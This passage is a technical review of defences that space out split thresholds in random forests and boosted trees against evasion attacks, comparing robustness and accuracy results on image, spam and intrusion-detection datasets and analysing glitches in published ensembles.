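### Spacing or feature grouping

At the largest budgets, all four 101-tree forests used feature groups as well as spacing, with five groups for Fashion-MNIST, four for MNIST, two for REWEMA and six for Webspam. Their gains may therefore come partly from the grouping.

Grouping can make a forest more robust without any spacing. Calzavara and colleagues showed this in 2021 with their partitioned forests, which they tested against attackers who can change a few features. With four groups, only about 25 of 101 trees can use any one pixel, so changing that pixel can't overturn a unanimous vote, whatever the thresholds are.

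Grouping should help less against the attacker in the 2023 experiment, because an L∞ attacker can change pixels in every group at once. Grouping could still help by making trees use pixels they would otherwise leave out.

Several forests with a single group also became much more robust, so grouping can't be the whole explanation. Every tree in these forests could use every pixel. On MNIST at a budget of 0.01, the 101-tree forest's robustness still rose from about 0.77 to 0.97. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.015, the small forest's rose from 0.60 to 0.88. For the four forests with the largest budgets, the published results don't show how much of the gain came from grouping and how much from spacing out the thresholds. Separating the two effects would require training an ordinary forest on the same groups without moving its thresholds.

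Even the single-group forests differ from ordinary ones in more than the spacing of their thresholds. The training method favours trees with few conflicting features, and these trees may use unusual features. The experiment lacks a control forest with the same selection of trees but unmoved thresholds, which would show what the selection contributes.

### What these tasks can show

The two image tasks suit the defence unusually well. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a tree that can't split on one pixel can often use the next one with little loss of accuracy. The classes are also easy to tell apart. When accuracy is 0.99, many votes are probably close to unanimous, and spacing protects those votes best. Telling 2s from 6s is much simpler than recognising all ten digits. Calzavara and colleagues note that any task with more classes can be turned into several two-class tasks,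 but they did not test such a task.

All four datasets in the forest experiment have at least 254 features, so it offers no evidence about datasets with only a few dozen, such as many business datasets. With fewer features, each tree has fewer alternatives when a threshold is already taken.

For malware, the attacker in the tests is also unrealistic. A change of 0.015 can't turn one category into another, so a forest that relies on categorical features is safe from it almost by definition. But a real malware author may be able to change a property of a file outright, for example by adding or removing a component, and the score of 0.88 on REWEMA doesn't apply to that kind of attack.

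### No robustly trained rival

The experiment compares large-spread forests only with undefended forests. The researchers describe their work as complementary to methods that train trees for robustness, but the experiment does not show how spacing out thresholds compares with those methods as a way to gain robustness.

Results for one such method on the same digits suggest that it would be a strong competitor. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) describes a form of robust splitting, which chooses each threshold by how well it separates the training data after an attacker has moved the points. On MNIST 2s and 6s, this method raised a random forest's average L∞ distance to the nearest evasion from 0.041 to 0.266. Accuracy was 99.35% with and without the defence. The average of 0.266 is almost 18 times the largest budget in the 2023 experiment.

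The two sets of results still can't be ranked against each other. The averages come from 100 test images and from deeper trees, with a maximum depth of 14 instead of 6. An average distance also doesn't give the share of images that are robust at a particular budget, because very small changes can flip some images even when the average is high. The undefended forest in that study had an average distance of 0.041, yet an attacker with a budget of 0.015 could flip roughly a third of the images for the ordinary forest of Calzavara and colleagues.

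The robust forest's training allowed for changes of up to 0.3. Spacing could hardly protect against changes that large, because thresholds in different trees would have to be more than 0.6 apart, so at most two trees could split on any one pixel.

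## Experiments on boosted trees

Spacing out thresholds reduced accuracy much less in boosted trees than in forests. Calzavara and colleagues published the final version of their boosted-tree study at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. Their large-spread models for L∞ attackers were as accurate as ordinary ones, and those for L0 and L1 attackers were at most 3 percentage points less accurate. The effect on robustness is harder to establish, because the verifiers often ran out of time on the ordinary models. The large-spread models were certainly more robust in 12 of 27 comparisons and less robust in 2.

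### The models and the attackers

The experiment used three of the datasets from the forest experiment: Fashion-MNIST, MNIST and Webspam. The researchers trained on 55% of each dataset, chose the settings on 15% and tested on the remaining 30%. They cut the Webspam test set to about 4,160 inputs, the size of the Fashion-MNIST test set.

For each dataset, they trained ordinary LightGBM models of up to 500 trees and stopped training early if 50 rounds brought no improvement. They tried 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 leaves per tree and kept the model with the highest validation accuracy. They then repeated the search with the large-spread condition enforced, for L∞, L0 and L1 attackers at three budgets each.

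The 27 comparisons therefore involve only three ordinary models, one per dataset. There are probably fewer than 27 distinct large-spread models too. Against an L0 attacker, no two trees may share a feature, whatever the budget, so one model per dataset can be used for all three L0 budgets. The identical accuracies and verification times in those rows are consistent with this.

The researchers ignored robustness in both searches to keep the comparison fair, because CARVE-GBM is fast enough to measure the robustness of every candidate large-spread model but the verifiers for ordinary models are too slow to do the same. The comparison therefore leaves out a practical advantage of large-spread models, which can be selected for robustness as well as accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.01, for example, the large-spread model chosen for its accuracy had a robustness of 0.89. Another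 large-spread model in the study, with 101 trees and 64 leaves per tree, had the same accuracy of 0.97 and a robustness of 0.92.

Ordinary ensembles can also be tuned for robustness if they are small enough to verify. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* describes a search that tuned them by checking a small sample of validation inputs. On some datasets, the ordinary models it found were about as robust as models trained to resist attacks. But on a dataset of fraudulent payments, the ordinary boosted model had an accuracy of 0.76 and a robustness of only 0.03.

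Calzavara's team verified the ordinary models with SILVA for L∞ attackers and with mixed-integer programming for the other two, allowing ten seconds per input. When a verifier ran out of time, they reported a range.

### Accuracy depends on the room for thresholds

The next table compares accuracy with the capacity limit, the largest number of trees that can split on a feature ranging from 0 to 1.

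| Dataset | Attacker | Budget k | Most trees per feature | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞ | 0.005 to 0.015 | 100 to 34 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1 | 0.1 and 0.15 | 5 and 4 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L0 | 1 to 3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.01 to 0.03 | 50 to 17 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
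| MNIST | L1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 10 to 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | L0 | 1 to 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Webspam | L∞ | 0.0004 to 0.0008 | 1,250 to 625 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Webspam | L1 | 0.002 | 250 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Webspam | L1 | 0.003 and 0.004 | 167 and 125 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Webspam | L0 | 1 to 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

On Fashion-MNIST and Webspam, accuracy fell only when the limit became tight, but the limit at which it fell differed greatly between the two. Fashion-MNIST lost no accuracy with room for ten trees per pixel, while Webspam lost 2 points with room for 250 trees per feature. Webspam's skewed features, which leave room for fewer trees than the limit nominally allows, at least partly explain the difference. MNIST, where neighbouring pixels can substitute for one another, lost no accuracy even when each pixel could appear in only one tree.

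The researchers call a 3-point loss of accuracy acceptable, but it roughly quadruples the filter's error rate on Webspam when nobody attacks, from about 1% to about 4%.

All three tasks have two classes, which the conference's reviewers listed as a concern. More classes would probably leave less room for thresholds. The usual design, described in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019), trains a separate set of boosted trees for each class and picks the class with the highest total. One altered pixel could then change the outputs of trees in several sets. To limit its effect to a single tree, the thresholds on that pixel would have to be far apart across all the sets. With room for ten trees per pixel, each of ten classes would get an average of one tree per pixel.

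### The 27 robustness comparisons

Each cell gives the robustness of the ordinary model, then that of the large-spread model. The ordinary model's robustness is shown as a range where the verifier left some inputs unresolved. The budgets are the same as in the accuracy table, from smallest to largest.

| Dataset | Attacker | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
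| Fashion-MNIST | L∞ | 0.92–0.94 / 0.96 | 0.69–0.93 / 0.89 | 0.47–0.89 / 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L0 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1 | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.91–0.95 / 0.98 | 0.75–0.95 / 0.97 |
| MNIST | L0 | 0.56–0.98 / 0.99 | 0.46–0.88 / 0.98 | 0.23–0.65 / 0.96 |
| MNIST | L1 | 0.82–0.92 / 0.99 | 0.82–0.90 / 0.96 | 0.80–0.88 / 0.84 |
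| Webspam | L∞ | 0.82–0.98 / 0.97 | 0.71–0.97 / 0.97 | 0.61–0.97 / 0.96 |
| Webspam | L0 | unknown / 0.91 | unknown / 0.86 | unknown / 0.79 |
| Webspam | L1 | unknown / 0.95 | unknown / 0.93 | unknown / 0.89 |

Sorting the cells by where the large-spread score lies gives these counts:

| Dataset | Above the ordinary score or range | Equal | Inside the range | Below | No comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
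| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Webspam | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Eight of the 12 certain gains are on MNIST, and none is on Webspam, the only security dataset of the three. Many of the gains may also be small, because in eight of the 12 cases the large-spread model scores at most 3 points above the ordinary model's highest possible score. The other four are all on MNIST, against L0 attackers with the two larger budgets and L1 attackers with the two smaller ones.

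The largest gain is on MNIST against an attacker who can change any three pixels by any amount. The ordinary model is robust on at most 65% of the images, and the large-spread model on 96%. Both models have 99% accuracy, so the share of images classified correctly but not robustly falls from at least 34% to 3%. This fits the theory, under which the defence works best against attackers who can change only a few features.

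On Fashion-MNIST, the two models scored almost the same against this attacker, at 0.86 and 0.85. The ordinary model there already withstood most attacks on three pixels, so it had much less room to improve. The scores are rounded and come from about 4,160 test images, so a gap of 1 point in either direction means little.

The other case in which the large-spread model did worse is more serious. On Fashion-MNIST against an L1 attacker with a budget of 0.15, robustness fell from 0.72 to 0.66 and accuracy from 0.97 to 0.96. The large-spread model made more mistakes without an attack and was also easier to evade, with the fragile share rising from 0.25 to 0.30. Part of the gap could come from false alarms, if CARVE-GBM rounded the L1 distances too coarsely. The study doesn't give the rounding precision.

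The advantage of large-spread models generally grew with the attacker's budget in the forest experiment, but against L1 attackers it shrank as the budget grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the large-spread model was 2 points ahead at budgets of 0.05 and 0.1 but 6 points behind at 0.15. On MNIST, its robustness dropped from 0.99 to 0.84 as the budget tripled, and its lead went from at least 7 points to uncertain.

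### What the wide ranges leave open

On Webspam, against the strongest L∞ attacker, the ordinary model's robustness is between 0.61 and 0.97, and the large-spread model's is 0.96. Calzavara and colleagues rightly call a range this wide unacceptable for a security check. The experiment also doesn't establish that the large-spread model is more robust here, because the true difference could be anything from a gain of 35 percentage points to a loss of 1.

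A rough calculation shows that the difference could easily be close to zero. Of every 100 pages, SILVA proved 61 robust and left 36 unresolved. The other 3 were not robust, and the model misclassified about 1 of those even without an attack. Of the roughly 63 correctly classified pages that SILVA resolved, 61 (97%) were therefore robust. If the unresolved pages were robust at the same rate, the ordinary model would score about 0.96, the same as the large-spread model.

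The next table applies this calculation to all six cases in which the large-spread score falls inside the range.

| Dataset | Attacker and budget | Ordinary, rough estimate | Large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞, 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞, 0.015 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Webspam | L∞, 0.0004 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Webspam | L∞, 0.0006 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
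| Webspam | L∞, 0.0008 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The estimates assume that inputs that are hard to verify are as vulnerable as the rest, which may well be wrong. If they are more vulnerable, the ordinary models are less robust than the table suggests. Even so, the estimates show why a large-spread score near the top of a range shouldn't count as a gain.

The researchers did not report the ordinary model's robustness to L0 and L1 attackers on Webspam, so we cannot tell whether the large-spread model improves on it there. Against three changed features, the large-spread model scores 0.79, which is 9 points above what a filter would get by always naming the more common class.

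### Does a smaller model explain the losses?

Calzavara and colleagues say the losses occur when the best large-spread model is noticeably smaller than the best ordinary one, and therefore less robust in practice. They don't give the sizes of the chosen models.

The capacity limit supports the first half of this explanation. At an L1 budget of 0.15, the image datasets have room for at most 209 trees with 16 leaves each if no tree uses the same pixel twice, and fewer if the trees are larger. Against L0 attackers, the limit is 52 trees. The search for the ordinary model allowed up to 500 trees with up to 256 leaves each.

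A small model could also be easier to evade. Suppose that every tree in a large-spread model adds 0.05 to the score of the correct class, and that changing one pixel turns one tree's contribution into −0.05. With 50 trees the total is 2.5, and the attacker has to change 25 pixels to bring it to zero. With 200 trees the total is 10, and the attacker has to change 100. Real trees contribute unequal amounts, but the attacker generally has to change the outputs of fewer trees when a large-spread model is small.

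However, the large-spread model for MNIST was far more robust than the best ordinary model, even though it was probably much smaller. In the timing tests, mixed-integer programming took only 23 seconds to check 500 MNIST images against L0 attackers on an ordinary model of the same size as the large-spread one. On the best ordinary model, it left 42% of the images unresolved after ten seconds each, which suggests that this model was much larger. If small size does reduce robustness, keeping the trees' features separate more than made up for it here.

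Small size might even have helped. Other studies disagree about whether large ensembles are more or less robust than small ones:

- *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports tests of ordinary random forests with depths of 3 to 9 and 5 to 125 trees. For each forest, the researchers looked for the L∞ budget at which an attacker could flip about a tenth of the correct predictions. On large or complex datasets, this budget tended to be smaller for deeper forests, so the deeper forests were easier to evade. The number of trees had little or no clear effect.
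- *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) covers boosted trees trained to withstand L∞ attacks. Trees of depth 4 were more robust than trees of depth 2 on every dataset. Trees of depth 8 improved on depth 4 only on some of them, including the task of telling 2s from 6s.
- Chen and colleagues found that robust training sometimes needs larger trees to keep its accuracy. Their robust boosted models had deeper trees than the ordinary ones on 3 of 11 datasets.

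Larger trees thus seem to help when the training algorithm accounts for the attacker, and may do harm when it doesn't. The large-spread training algorithm falls between the two, since it keeps the thresholds apart but otherwise fits the unaltered data. The findings on ordinary forests may so be more relevant here, though forests and boosted trees can behave differently. Einziger and colleagues concluded that some configurations of boosted models are inherently more robust than others, which is a good reason to compare models with the same settings.

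When the room for thresholds runs out, size changes, and later trees also have to use worse thresholds or less informative pixels, so their scores support the correct class less strongly. The change in size, the weaker scores, or both could explain the drop in robustness on Fashion-MNIST with an L1 budget of 0.15.

The ordinary models from the timing tests could help separate these causes, but the researchers reported only how long the verifier took on each one. If the matching ordinary model for Fashion-MNIST scored well above 0.66, size alone could not explain the loss. A score of about 0.66 or lower would make the size explanation much more convincing.

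The same models could also provide the missing Webspam comparisons. Mixed-integer programming took less than two seconds per page on average, so it probably resolved most of the pages.

### Large-spread forests and large-spread boosted trees

The final version of the study compares large-spread boosted models with the large-spread forests from the 2023 experiment, a test that was not in the 2024 preprint by Calzavara and colleagues. All the models have 101 trees with at most 64 leaves each. In the forests, this limit follows from a maximum depth of 6. The table gives the results for L∞ attackers.

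| Dataset | Budget k | Accuracy, forest | Accuracy, boosted | Robustness, forest | Robustness, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.010 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
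| Webspam | 0.0002 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Webspam | 0.0004 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The researchers also tested L1 and L2 attackers with the same budgets, for 27 comparisons in all. The boosted models were more accurate in 18 and equally accurate in the other nine, all on MNIST. They were more robust in 26. The robustness scores against L∞ attackers are exact for both kinds of model, so wide ranges are not a problem.

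The exception is Fashion-MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.015, where the forest's robustness was 0.89 and the boosted model's was 0.88. The boosted model was 5 points more accurate, but an attacker could flip its predictions on 9% of all images, compared with 3% for the forest. It would still make fewer errors than the forest unless an attacker targeted more than about 83% of the images.

The largest differences are on Webspam. At a budget of 0.0006, the boosted model's accuracy was 0.97 and the forest's was 0.85. The boosted model was also 14 points more robust, with 12 points coming from its higher accuracy and 2 from a smaller fragile share. Calzavara and colleagues credit the improvement to both the large-spread condition and the higher accuracy. But both models satisfy the condition, so it can't by itself explain the difference in robustness.

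### Where the accuracy cost comes from

Part of the accuracy gap between the two large-spread models is unrelated to spacing. On Webspam, ordinary boosted trees had an accuracy of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for the ordinary forest of 101 trees. The gap was about 5 points between these ordinary models and about 12 between the large-spread ones. On Fashion-MNIST at the largest L∞ budget, the gap grew from 1 point to 5. These figures are approximate because the ordinary boosted models could have up to 500 trees.

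Spacing lowered the Webspam forest's accuracy by 9 points. The large-spread boosted model with 101 trees was only 2 points less accurate than the best ordinary boosted model. When the researchers tuned the large-spread model's size for the same budget, its accuracy reached 0.99, which closed the gap. The spacing condition therefore doesn't force a large loss of accuracy at this budget. Most of the forest's loss must come from the way its training algorithm satisfied the condition, or from the forest's inability to make up for poor splits.

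Later trees in the boosted model could correct errors caused by randomly moving thresholds, whereas the forest's trees kept equal votes however much the moves had damaged them. The study doesn't include a forest trained with forbidden thresholds, which would show how much of the loss comes from moving thresholds after training.

Better training can't entirely remove the drop in accuracy when the budget is large. Against L0 and L1 attackers on Webspam, even the tuned boosted models lost 2 or 3 points, probably because the condition itself left too few useful thresholds for the later trees.

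## Evidence from spam filters, intrusion detectors and published models

The experiments on REWEMA and Webspam, two security datasets, mostly assumed an attacker who can shift any feature by the same small amount. Real attackers can change some features easily and others only with difficulty or not at all. Tests on Twitter spam and on network traffic account for these differences. The Twitter tests used large-spread models, and the network traffic tests examined whether ordinary ensembles need a defence at all.

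### What a change costs a spammer

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, collected 6,125 posts from an underground forum that offered Twitter accounts for sale. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those with longer names. Prices also rose with the number of followers. A spammer therefore has to pay to look more popular but can write different tweets for almost nothing.

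The researchers call a feature low-cost if an attacker can give it any value without much time, effort or money. Their dataset of 40,000 Twitter accounts has 15 features, eight of them low-cost: the length of the name (from five characters up), the length of the profile description, the total and daily tweet counts, and four measures of how often the tweets contain links or mention other users. Their dataset of 422,672 links posted on Twitter has 25 features, four of them low-cost. Many of the other 21 describe the chain of redirects behind a link, which a single spammer can't easily control.

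Leaving out the low-cost features would stop attackers from exploiting them, but the filter would catch less spam. Ten boosted trees that used only the expensive features caught 79.9% of the spam links, while an ordinary ten-tree model that used all the features caught 99.0%.

### Three properties tested on Twitter spam

Calzavara and colleagues trained large-spread boosted trees on both datasets and checked three properties that Chen, Liao and colleagues had defined. Each property limits how far an attacker can move the model's total score T̂. In these models the score is the logarithm of the odds that the input is spam, so a score of zero means a 50% probability of spam.

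- **Stability.** If x and z differ only in one low-cost feature, then |T̂(x) − T̂(z)| ≤ 8. The researchers tested one feature per dataset, the number of tweets a day for accounts and the number of tweets for links.
- **Maximum score decrease.** If x and z differ only in low-cost features, then T̂(x) − T̂(z) ≤ ln(0.98/0.02), which is about 3.89. In the tests, the attacker could change only one of these features at a time.
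- **Small neighbourhood.** If no feature changes by more than ε standard deviations, then |T̂(x) − T̂(z)| ≤ c · ε. For accounts, ε was 0.1 and the limit was 5. For links, ε was 1.5 and the limit was 15.

The original definitions are global, so they must hold for every possible input x. Calzavara and colleagues checked local versions, one test input at a time. CARVE-GBM calculates the attacker's largest possible gain, and the property holds if that gain is within the limit.

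The table gives the results, with the change from the best ordinary model in brackets. The F1 score combines the share of spam that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Dataset | Property | Accuracy | F1 score | Test inputs that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Stability | 0.95 (0.00) | 0.95 (−0.01) | 100% |
| Accounts | Maximum score decrease | 0.94 (−0.01) | 0.94 (−0.02) | 100% |
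| Accounts | Small neighbourhood | 0.93 (−0.02) | 0.93 (−0.03) | 100% |
| Links | Stability | 0.97 (−0.02) | 0.97 (−0.02) | 100% |
| Links | Maximum score decrease | 0.99 (0.00) | 0.98 (−0.01) | 100% |
| Links | Small neighbourhood | 0.99 (0.00) | 0.98 (−0.01) | 100% |

Verifying a whole test set, including the links set with its 63,401 entries, took at most 12 seconds. The small losses are encouraging because these datasets have far fewer features than those in the earlier experiments, which had at least 254.

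One of the accuracy losses probably has little to do with spacing. On the links dataset, the model trained for stability may use the number of tweets in only one tree, and its accuracy fell by 2 points. The model trained for maximum score decrease has the same restriction on that feature and three others, yet its accuracy didn't fall. This model also meets the spacing condition for stability, so that condition can't have forced the loss. The loss must come from how the researchers trained or selected the first model.

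The small-neighbourhood result for links is also surprising, because thresholds in different trees had to be more than three standard deviations apart. The task may be easy enough for a few large trees to handle. The ordinary ten-tree model of Chen, Liao and colleagues classified 98.7% of the links correctly with a maximum depth of 5, and the large-spread models could have up to 256 leaves per tree.

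### How demanding the properties are

Calzavara and colleagues did not check the properties on any ordinary model, so their tests don't measure a gain in security. They explain that no existing tool verifies these local properties directly on ordinary boosted trees, but Chen, Liao and colleagues had already verified the global versions on ordinary ensembles with an integer programme. Fixing one of the programme's two inputs should give a local check, though it might be too slow for models with hundreds of trees.

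Some of the limits also allow large changes in the predicted probability. A change of 8 in the score can take an account from a 98.2% probability of spam to 1.8%, so a spammer can still evade a model that is stable in this sense. The small-neighbourhood limit for accounts allows a drop from 92.4% to 7.6%, and the limit for links allows a drop from 99.94% to 0.06%.

Large-spread models meet the stability limit almost automatically, because only one tree uses the tested feature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and balanced classes, the first tree's leaf scores lie between about −0.2 and 0.2. Scores in later trees can be larger, but a model exceeds the limit only if two leaf scores in the same tree differ by more than 8.

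Maximum score decrease is more useful. It guarantees that if the model gives an input at least a 98% probability of being spam, changing one low-cost feature can't make the model classify it as legitimate. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs below 98%, and the study doesn't report how many spam inputs reach that level.

An ordinary model might fail some of these tests. Chen, Liao and colleagues found that their ten-tree XGBoost models violated the global versions of all three properties on both datasets. But as in sensitivity analysis, a single counterexample, even an unrealistic one, is enough for a violation, so the result doesn't show how many test accounts an ordinary model would fail on.

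The attacker who changes one feature at a time is also weaker than a real spammer, who raises both the total and the daily number of tweets by posting more. Chen, Liao and colleagues defined another property, redundancy, which requires an attacker to change features from several groups to overturn a high-confidence classification. They put features that change together, like these two counts, in the same group. The large-spread tests did not cover redundancy.

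Finally, the 100% in the table is not a robustness score, because none of the three properties requires the prediction to be correct.

### Ordinary ensembles on network traffic

Whether a detector needs the defence depends on how easily an attacker can evade it without one. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested ordinary ensembles on a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of network traffic. Each entry uses 82 features to describe a flow, an exchange of packets between two machines. Zaro trained a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300, and set each model's alarm threshold so that about 1% of harmless flows would trigger an alarm.

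The attacker could alter 42 of the features, mainly the number, size and timing of the packets that its own machine sends. It could not alter server replies, protocol fields or the control flags in packets. Zaro measured L∞ budgets in standard deviations of the features' logarithms. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can roughly double a typical feature, and with 0.5 it can multiply the feature by about five.

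Both models still detected more than 99% of the attack flows under every approximate attack, including a search that tried values on either side of the trees' thresholds. Zaro then ran an exact search, based on the mixed-integer programme of Kantchelian and colleagues, on up to 200 flows per type of attack in each of five runs. The results below are ranges because the solver left some flows undecided.

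| Budget | Random forest, share still detected | XGBoost, share still detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.8–99.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.8–99.3% | 99.3–99.7% |

At a budget of 0.2, even a perfect defence would keep at most 0.2% of the attack flows from evading detection, so a drop of one percentage point in the detection rate would outweigh the gain. At a budget of 0.5, thresholds in different trees would have to be more than one standard deviation apart. If a feature's values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, at most six trees could use it.

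Zaro suggests that the models resisted attack because many of their splits use features the attacker can't change, but did not test this. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) offers some support, though it had a different purpose. It found seven features in CIC-IDS2017 that can each separate attacks from harmless traffic with a single threshold at above 97% accuracy. Four of them describe packets sent back by the server. An ensemble that relies on features like these four is hard for Zaro's attacker to evade, however close together its thresholds are.

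Ordinary ensembles do much worse when the attacker can change every feature. In the tests by Rajhans and Khawarev, which had no protected features, a forest's accuracy on one traffic dataset fell almost to zero. Nassiri and colleagues also let the attacker alter every feature, after removing the seven that separated the classes too easily. In most settings, their attack on XGBoost and two other models produced more evasions than random noise of the same size. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026), which covers messages sent inside vehicles, reports isolated cases in which attacks on forests and XGBoost succeeded more than 90% of the time.

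Zaro's models had a more serious weakness in detecting attacks unlike any in their training data, and spacing out the thresholds would not fix it. When Zaro removed one type of attack from the training data and tested the models on it, average detection fell to 76.2% for the forest and 40.2% for XGBoost.

### Norm budgets and real attackers

A norm budget can overstate attackers' strength, because it allows evasions that an intruder might never find. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders normally can't inspect a deployed intrusion detector or query it freely. It argues that the most practical attacks are changes made without any knowledge of the model. In Zaro's tests, random changes of 0.5 standard deviations left detection at 100.0% for the forest and 99.9% for XGBoost.

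The altered records may also be impossible to produce. Between 74% and 93% of Zaro's altered flows broke a basic identity, such as the rule that bytes per second equal total bytes divided by duration. However, when Zaro recalculated the dependent features after every step, detection by the two tree models changed by at most 0.1 points under the strongest query attack.

A norm budget can also make attackers look weaker than they are. A spammer can set the number of daily tweets to any value, but a small L∞ budget allows only small changes. The same budget treats changes in followers and tweets as equally difficult, although only changing the number of followers costs much money.

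The large-spread condition can reflect some of these differences, because its argument applies to each feature separately. If an attacker can move feature f by at most k_f in either direction, thresholds on f in different trees need to be more than 2k_f apart. If the attacker can only raise the feature, for example by adding content to a file, the reachable interval is half as long, so a distance of more than k_f is enough.

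If the costs of changing separate features add up, CARVE-GBM's knapsack calculation could in principle also verify models using dollars instead of distances. The Twitter tests only separated cheap features from expensive ones, without giving any of them a price.

### Glitches in published models

Small changes can cause trouble even without an attacker. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, study places where a model's output jumps one way and straight back again as a single feature rises. One of their examples is an XGBoost model that estimates whether a breast tumour is malignant. With all other features fixed, the average number of concave points in the cell outlines rises slightly:

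| Concave points (scaled) | Model's estimate of malignancy |
|---|---|
| 0.0507 | 0.80 |
| 0.0526 | 0.29 |
| 0.0539 | 0.71 |

More concave points usually indicate a higher risk, so the dip makes no medical sense. Three oncologists independently confirmed that it was an anomaly.

Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in feature i, with x between the other two. The output at x must be either lower than both of the others or higher than both. The glitch has a magnitude of at least α if

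min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻| ≥ α.

A glitch is therefore large when both jumps are big and the three inputs are close together.

Chandra and colleagues' search tool, Vikriti, extends the mixed-integer programme of Kantchelian and colleagues. It makes three copies of the variables, one for each input, and requires the inputs to agree on every feature except one and the middle input to get a different class from the other two. Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4.

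They searched 15 models, most of them published by other researchers, for glitches of magnitude 0.001 or more on features scaled from 0 to 1. Every model had a glitch in at least one feature. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Trees | Features | Features with a glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, ordinary | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Breast tumours, robustly trained | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Diabetes, ordinary | 20 | 8 | 8 |
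| Diabetes, robustly trained | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Webspam, ordinary | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Webspam, robustly trained | 100 | 76 | at least 68 |
| Bankruptcy | 200 | 16 | 16 |
| Steel plate defects | 500 | 21 | 19 |

This search covers all possible inputs, including many that would never occur. Glitches were much rarer near real data. Around randomly chosen test inputs for ten of the models, the researchers found 177 glitches and 5,440 places where a small change could flip the prediction. A defence that removed every glitch would therefore leave most opportunities for evasion in place.

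### Which glitches spacing can prevent

Chandra and colleagues did not test large-spread models, but the effect of spacing follows from the definition of a glitch. The output has to change twice between x⁻ and x⁺, so at least two thresholds on the feature must lie between them. In a large-spread ensemble, thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, so all the thresholds within a glitch at most 2k wide must belong to the same tree.

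Spacing rules out narrow glitches that two trees create together. Suppose one tree lowers an email's spam score by 0.3 when the average sentence is longer than 10 words, and another raises it by 0.3 above 10.5 words. The score then dips between 10 and 10.5 words. With a budget of 2, the thresholds must be more than 4 apart, so this pair isn't allowed.

However, spacing may simply widen the dip. If the second threshold moves to 15, the score is low for all emails with an average sentence length between 10 and 15 words. The magnitude falls from nearly 0.6 to nearly 0.06 because the same jumps are now ten times as far apart. The model has improved by the formal measure, but the wider dip affects more emails and may make it misclassify more of them.

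A glitch inside one tree can be as narrow as before. For example, a tree can give a score of 1 up to 10 words, 0 between 10 and 10.5 words, and 1 above that. The paper by Chandra and colleagues states that every glitch involves thresholds in two distinct trees, but this tree is a counterexample. Their proof shows only that there are two thresholds, which can both be in the same tree.

Spacing does limit the damage from such a tree. In a large-spread forest, a glitch at most 2k wide can change only one vote, so it can change the classification only when the margin is a single vote, such as 51 to 50. In a boosted model, the glitch can change the total by no more than the difference between two of that tree's leaves, though that may still be enough to cross the cut-off.

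Many wider glitches would also survive at the magnitude used in the search. With a budget of 0.015, two trees can create a glitch just over 0.03 wide. If both jumps are 0.1, its magnitude is about 3, far above the 0.001 used in Chandra and colleagues' search. Running Vikriti on a large-spread model and an ordinary one of the same size would show how many glitches the spacing removes.

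## Other ways of placing thresholds, and the comparison that is missing

Whether an attacker can disguise a particular email depends on how far the thresholds lie from that email, and the large-spread condition doesn't control that distance. Robust splitting targets it by scoring each threshold on training examples that an attacker has already moved. Researchers have developed several versions of robust splitting since 2019, and they are the obvious alternative to spacing.

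### Keeping thresholds away from the data

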